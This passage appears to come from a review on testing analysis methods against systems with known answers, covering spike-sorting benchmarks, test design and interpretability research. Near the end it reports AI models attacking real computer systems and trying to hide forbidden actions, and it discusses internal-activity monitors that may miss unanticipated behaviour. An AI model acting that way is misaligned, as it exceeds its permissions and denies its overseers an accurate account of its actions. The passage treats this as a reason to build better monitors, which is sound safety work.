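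Paired recordings can't expose a neuron that a program has invented, because the experimenters know the spikes of only one cell and the invented neuron might be another real one. A simulation can, because every neuron in it is known. Small samples are also a problem. One set of paired recordings had 15 known neurons, only 11 of which any program could sort, so wrongly splitting or merging a single neuron could change a program's average accuracy by as much as 0.05 and change which program ranked first.

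More recent paired recordings suggest that many earlier tests were too easy. Developers had validated their programs almost entirely on simulations, anaesthetised animals or tissue outside the body. For *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026) recorded from awake mice, and they conclude that the usual benchmarks probably overestimate accuracy in the awake brain. Missed spikes were concentrated where a neuron fired a rapid burst while its spikes overlapped with other neurons' spikes, and roughly half of the false positives probably came from separating overlapping spikes incorrectly. Errors like these depend on when other neurons fire, so they can look like a relationship between neurons and distort estimates of functional connectivity.

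Magland and colleagues warn that developers who introduce a new program may unintentionally choose simulations that favour it. In *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting*, Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues (2026) built a program called Lupin from the components that had done best on their own simulated recordings. Lupin outperformed the leading program, Kilosort4, on large simulated recordings but gave similar results on real ones. The simulations may have favoured Lupin, since the team also used them to choose its parts. Or Lupin may be better in ways that are hard to see in real recordings, where most of the right answers are unknown.

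### Designing the test

The awake mice show why a test should include realistic model mismatch. Adding one complication at a time helps identify what caused a drop in accuracy. Garcia and colleagues simulated the same neurons twice, once with a still electrode and once with a moving one, and used software to correct for the movement. Any difference in the results therefore came from the movement and its imperfect correction. They found that movement was the main obstacle for all modern sorting programs, whichever correction was used. They also gave each method of grouping spikes the true spike times, so mistakes in detecting spikes couldn't affect the comparison.

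Whoever runs the analysis shouldn't know the answer, because knowing it can influence choices such as where to record or how many patterns to look for. Jonas and Kording made both choices knowing how the chip worked. One person could instead build the system and keep its design secret until someone else has submitted an explanation, as Hopfield and Brody did with their simulated mouse.

Keeping the answers secret, however, prevents others from examining a program's mistakes. Magland and colleagues published all their data and answers so that anyone could do this, but developers could then tune their programs to the public recordings. Magland and colleagues think the risk is small, because it is hard to overfit 650 varied recordings and anyone can inspect the code and settings, but they expect both open and secret tests to be useful in the long run. A sensible compromise would be to develop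 a method on open data and judge it on a system that its developers have never seen.

A test also needs null systems, like the dead salmon and the random networks. It needs a positive control too, which the microprocessor study lacked, to show that the answer could be found. For a method that infers wiring, this could be a second method that recovers the connections from the same recordings, or a simpler circuit on which the first method already works. The control should be about as difficult as the real test, because a method that detects a very strong connection may still miss the weak ones that researchers care about.

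Testing a method on systems of only one size can make a problem seem more or less serious than it is at other sizes. Bullinaria and Chater's double dissociations disappeared as their networks grew, so a study of small networks alone would have overstated how common they are in large ones. The number of explanations that fitted Méloux and colleagues' networks rose steeply with size, so the smallest networks understated the problem. Testing several sizes shows whether a method gets better or worse as systems approach the size of the one that matters, although the trend may not continue.

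Researchers should also state in advance what would count as recovering the answer. In the tests of sorting programs, SpyKING CIRCUS was among the best for ten sets of recordings by average accuracy on neurons with strong signals, but it ranked much lower by the number of neurons it sorted with at least 80% accuracy. Both measures are reasonable, and a laboratory that needs as many well-sorted neurons as possible would prefer the second. But a developer who chose between them after seeing the results could present the same program as one of the best or as mediocre. Lindsay suggests preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they begin.

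### Recommendations in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have mostly responded to these tests by calling for more of them. Gurushankar and Grover conclude from the microprocessor study that researchers should test their tools rigorously on simulated data before using them on real data. Lindsay proposes a large grid with methods along one side and artificial networks along the other. The grid would show which kinds of network each method can explain and which method suits each kind. Analyses designed for a single experiment usually get no separate testing. For these, Lindsay suggests building a network that imitates the experiment.

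A shared testing platform can change practice, as one did in spike sorting. Developers of at least four of the ten programs used Magland and colleagues' results to improve their software. The platform also tested some of the quality checks that laboratories use when they have no ground truth. In one set of simulated recordings, a neuron's firing rate was a useful guide to accuracy for some programs but a poor one for another, so a check that works with one program may not work with another.

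A similar platform will be harder to build for methods that try to explain a computation. Two laboratories can easily agree on whether a neuron fired at a given moment, but not on whether a diagram captures how a network makes a decision. Lindsay hopes that having to grade such explanations will push neuroscientists to say what they mean by understanding.

The other main recommendation is to use better-controlled tasks, such as the experiments on a single computation that Jonas and Kording wanted. This partly conflicts with the wish to study natural behaviour. Researchers could use a known system to help settle how much control is enough, by analysing the same network during a simple task and a complicated one and seeing when the explanation starts to go wrong.

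### Recommendations in interpretability

Interpretability researchers can test an explanation much more directly, because they can disturb any unit by an exact amount, restore the network and repeat the experiment. As Lindsay notes, they can also intervene during training.

Exact interventions can still be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues point out that the results of activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another, can depend on how researchers alter the input and how they measure the effect. Repeating such an experiment would give the same result each time, but would not show whether another equally reasonable procedure would produce it too.

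*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, in which Hu and colleagues make this point, compares the two fields and draws out a series of questions for researchers to answer before they claim to have found a mechanism:

1. Does the behaviour depend on single neurons, features, circuits or patterns across many units?
2. Does the network use the information that researchers found there?
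3. What operation does each part perform?
4. How do the parts depend on one another?
5. What stays the same across training runs, tasks and sizes of model?

After answering the last question, researchers may need to return to the first. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different features that occupy much the same groups of directions, which suggests that the individual feature was the wrong thing to study. Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to say in advance what operation they think a part performs, and which later signals should and should not change when they disturb it.

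Hu and colleagues describe an earlier framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024), which applies lessons from cognitive neuroscience to interpretability, as high-level and conceptual. They say that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from results to claims about mechanisms. Researchers could use known systems to test whether Hu and colleagues' own five questions provide that logic. If a team answered all five correctly for a network whose design was hidden from it, that would be good evidence that they do. Confident but wrong answers would show where the questions need to be stricter.

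*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes using neuroscientists' tools to help explain AI systems and interpretability tools in neuroscience. Each transfer would rely on the argument from known to unknown systems. A method that works on a language model may need exact interventions or a complete recording, so before using it on a brain, researchers could test it on an artificial network with most of the units hidden and the interventions deliberately imprecise.

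Two leading companies have meanwhile moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly. Jack Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Its team had aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. It now puts more weight on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

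Lindsey first gives practical reasons for Anthropic's decision, which should not be read as a result of tests on chips or toy networks. Models have behaved badly in ways that need investigating, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss what it is doing. The team therefore wants to improve monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

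Such a monitor doesn't have to explain a whole network, so success is easier to define. But its users need to know how often it misses bad behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. They can measure these rates only on cases where they already know what the model was doing, and a monitor that does well on behaviour its developers planted may do worse on behaviour nobody anticipated.
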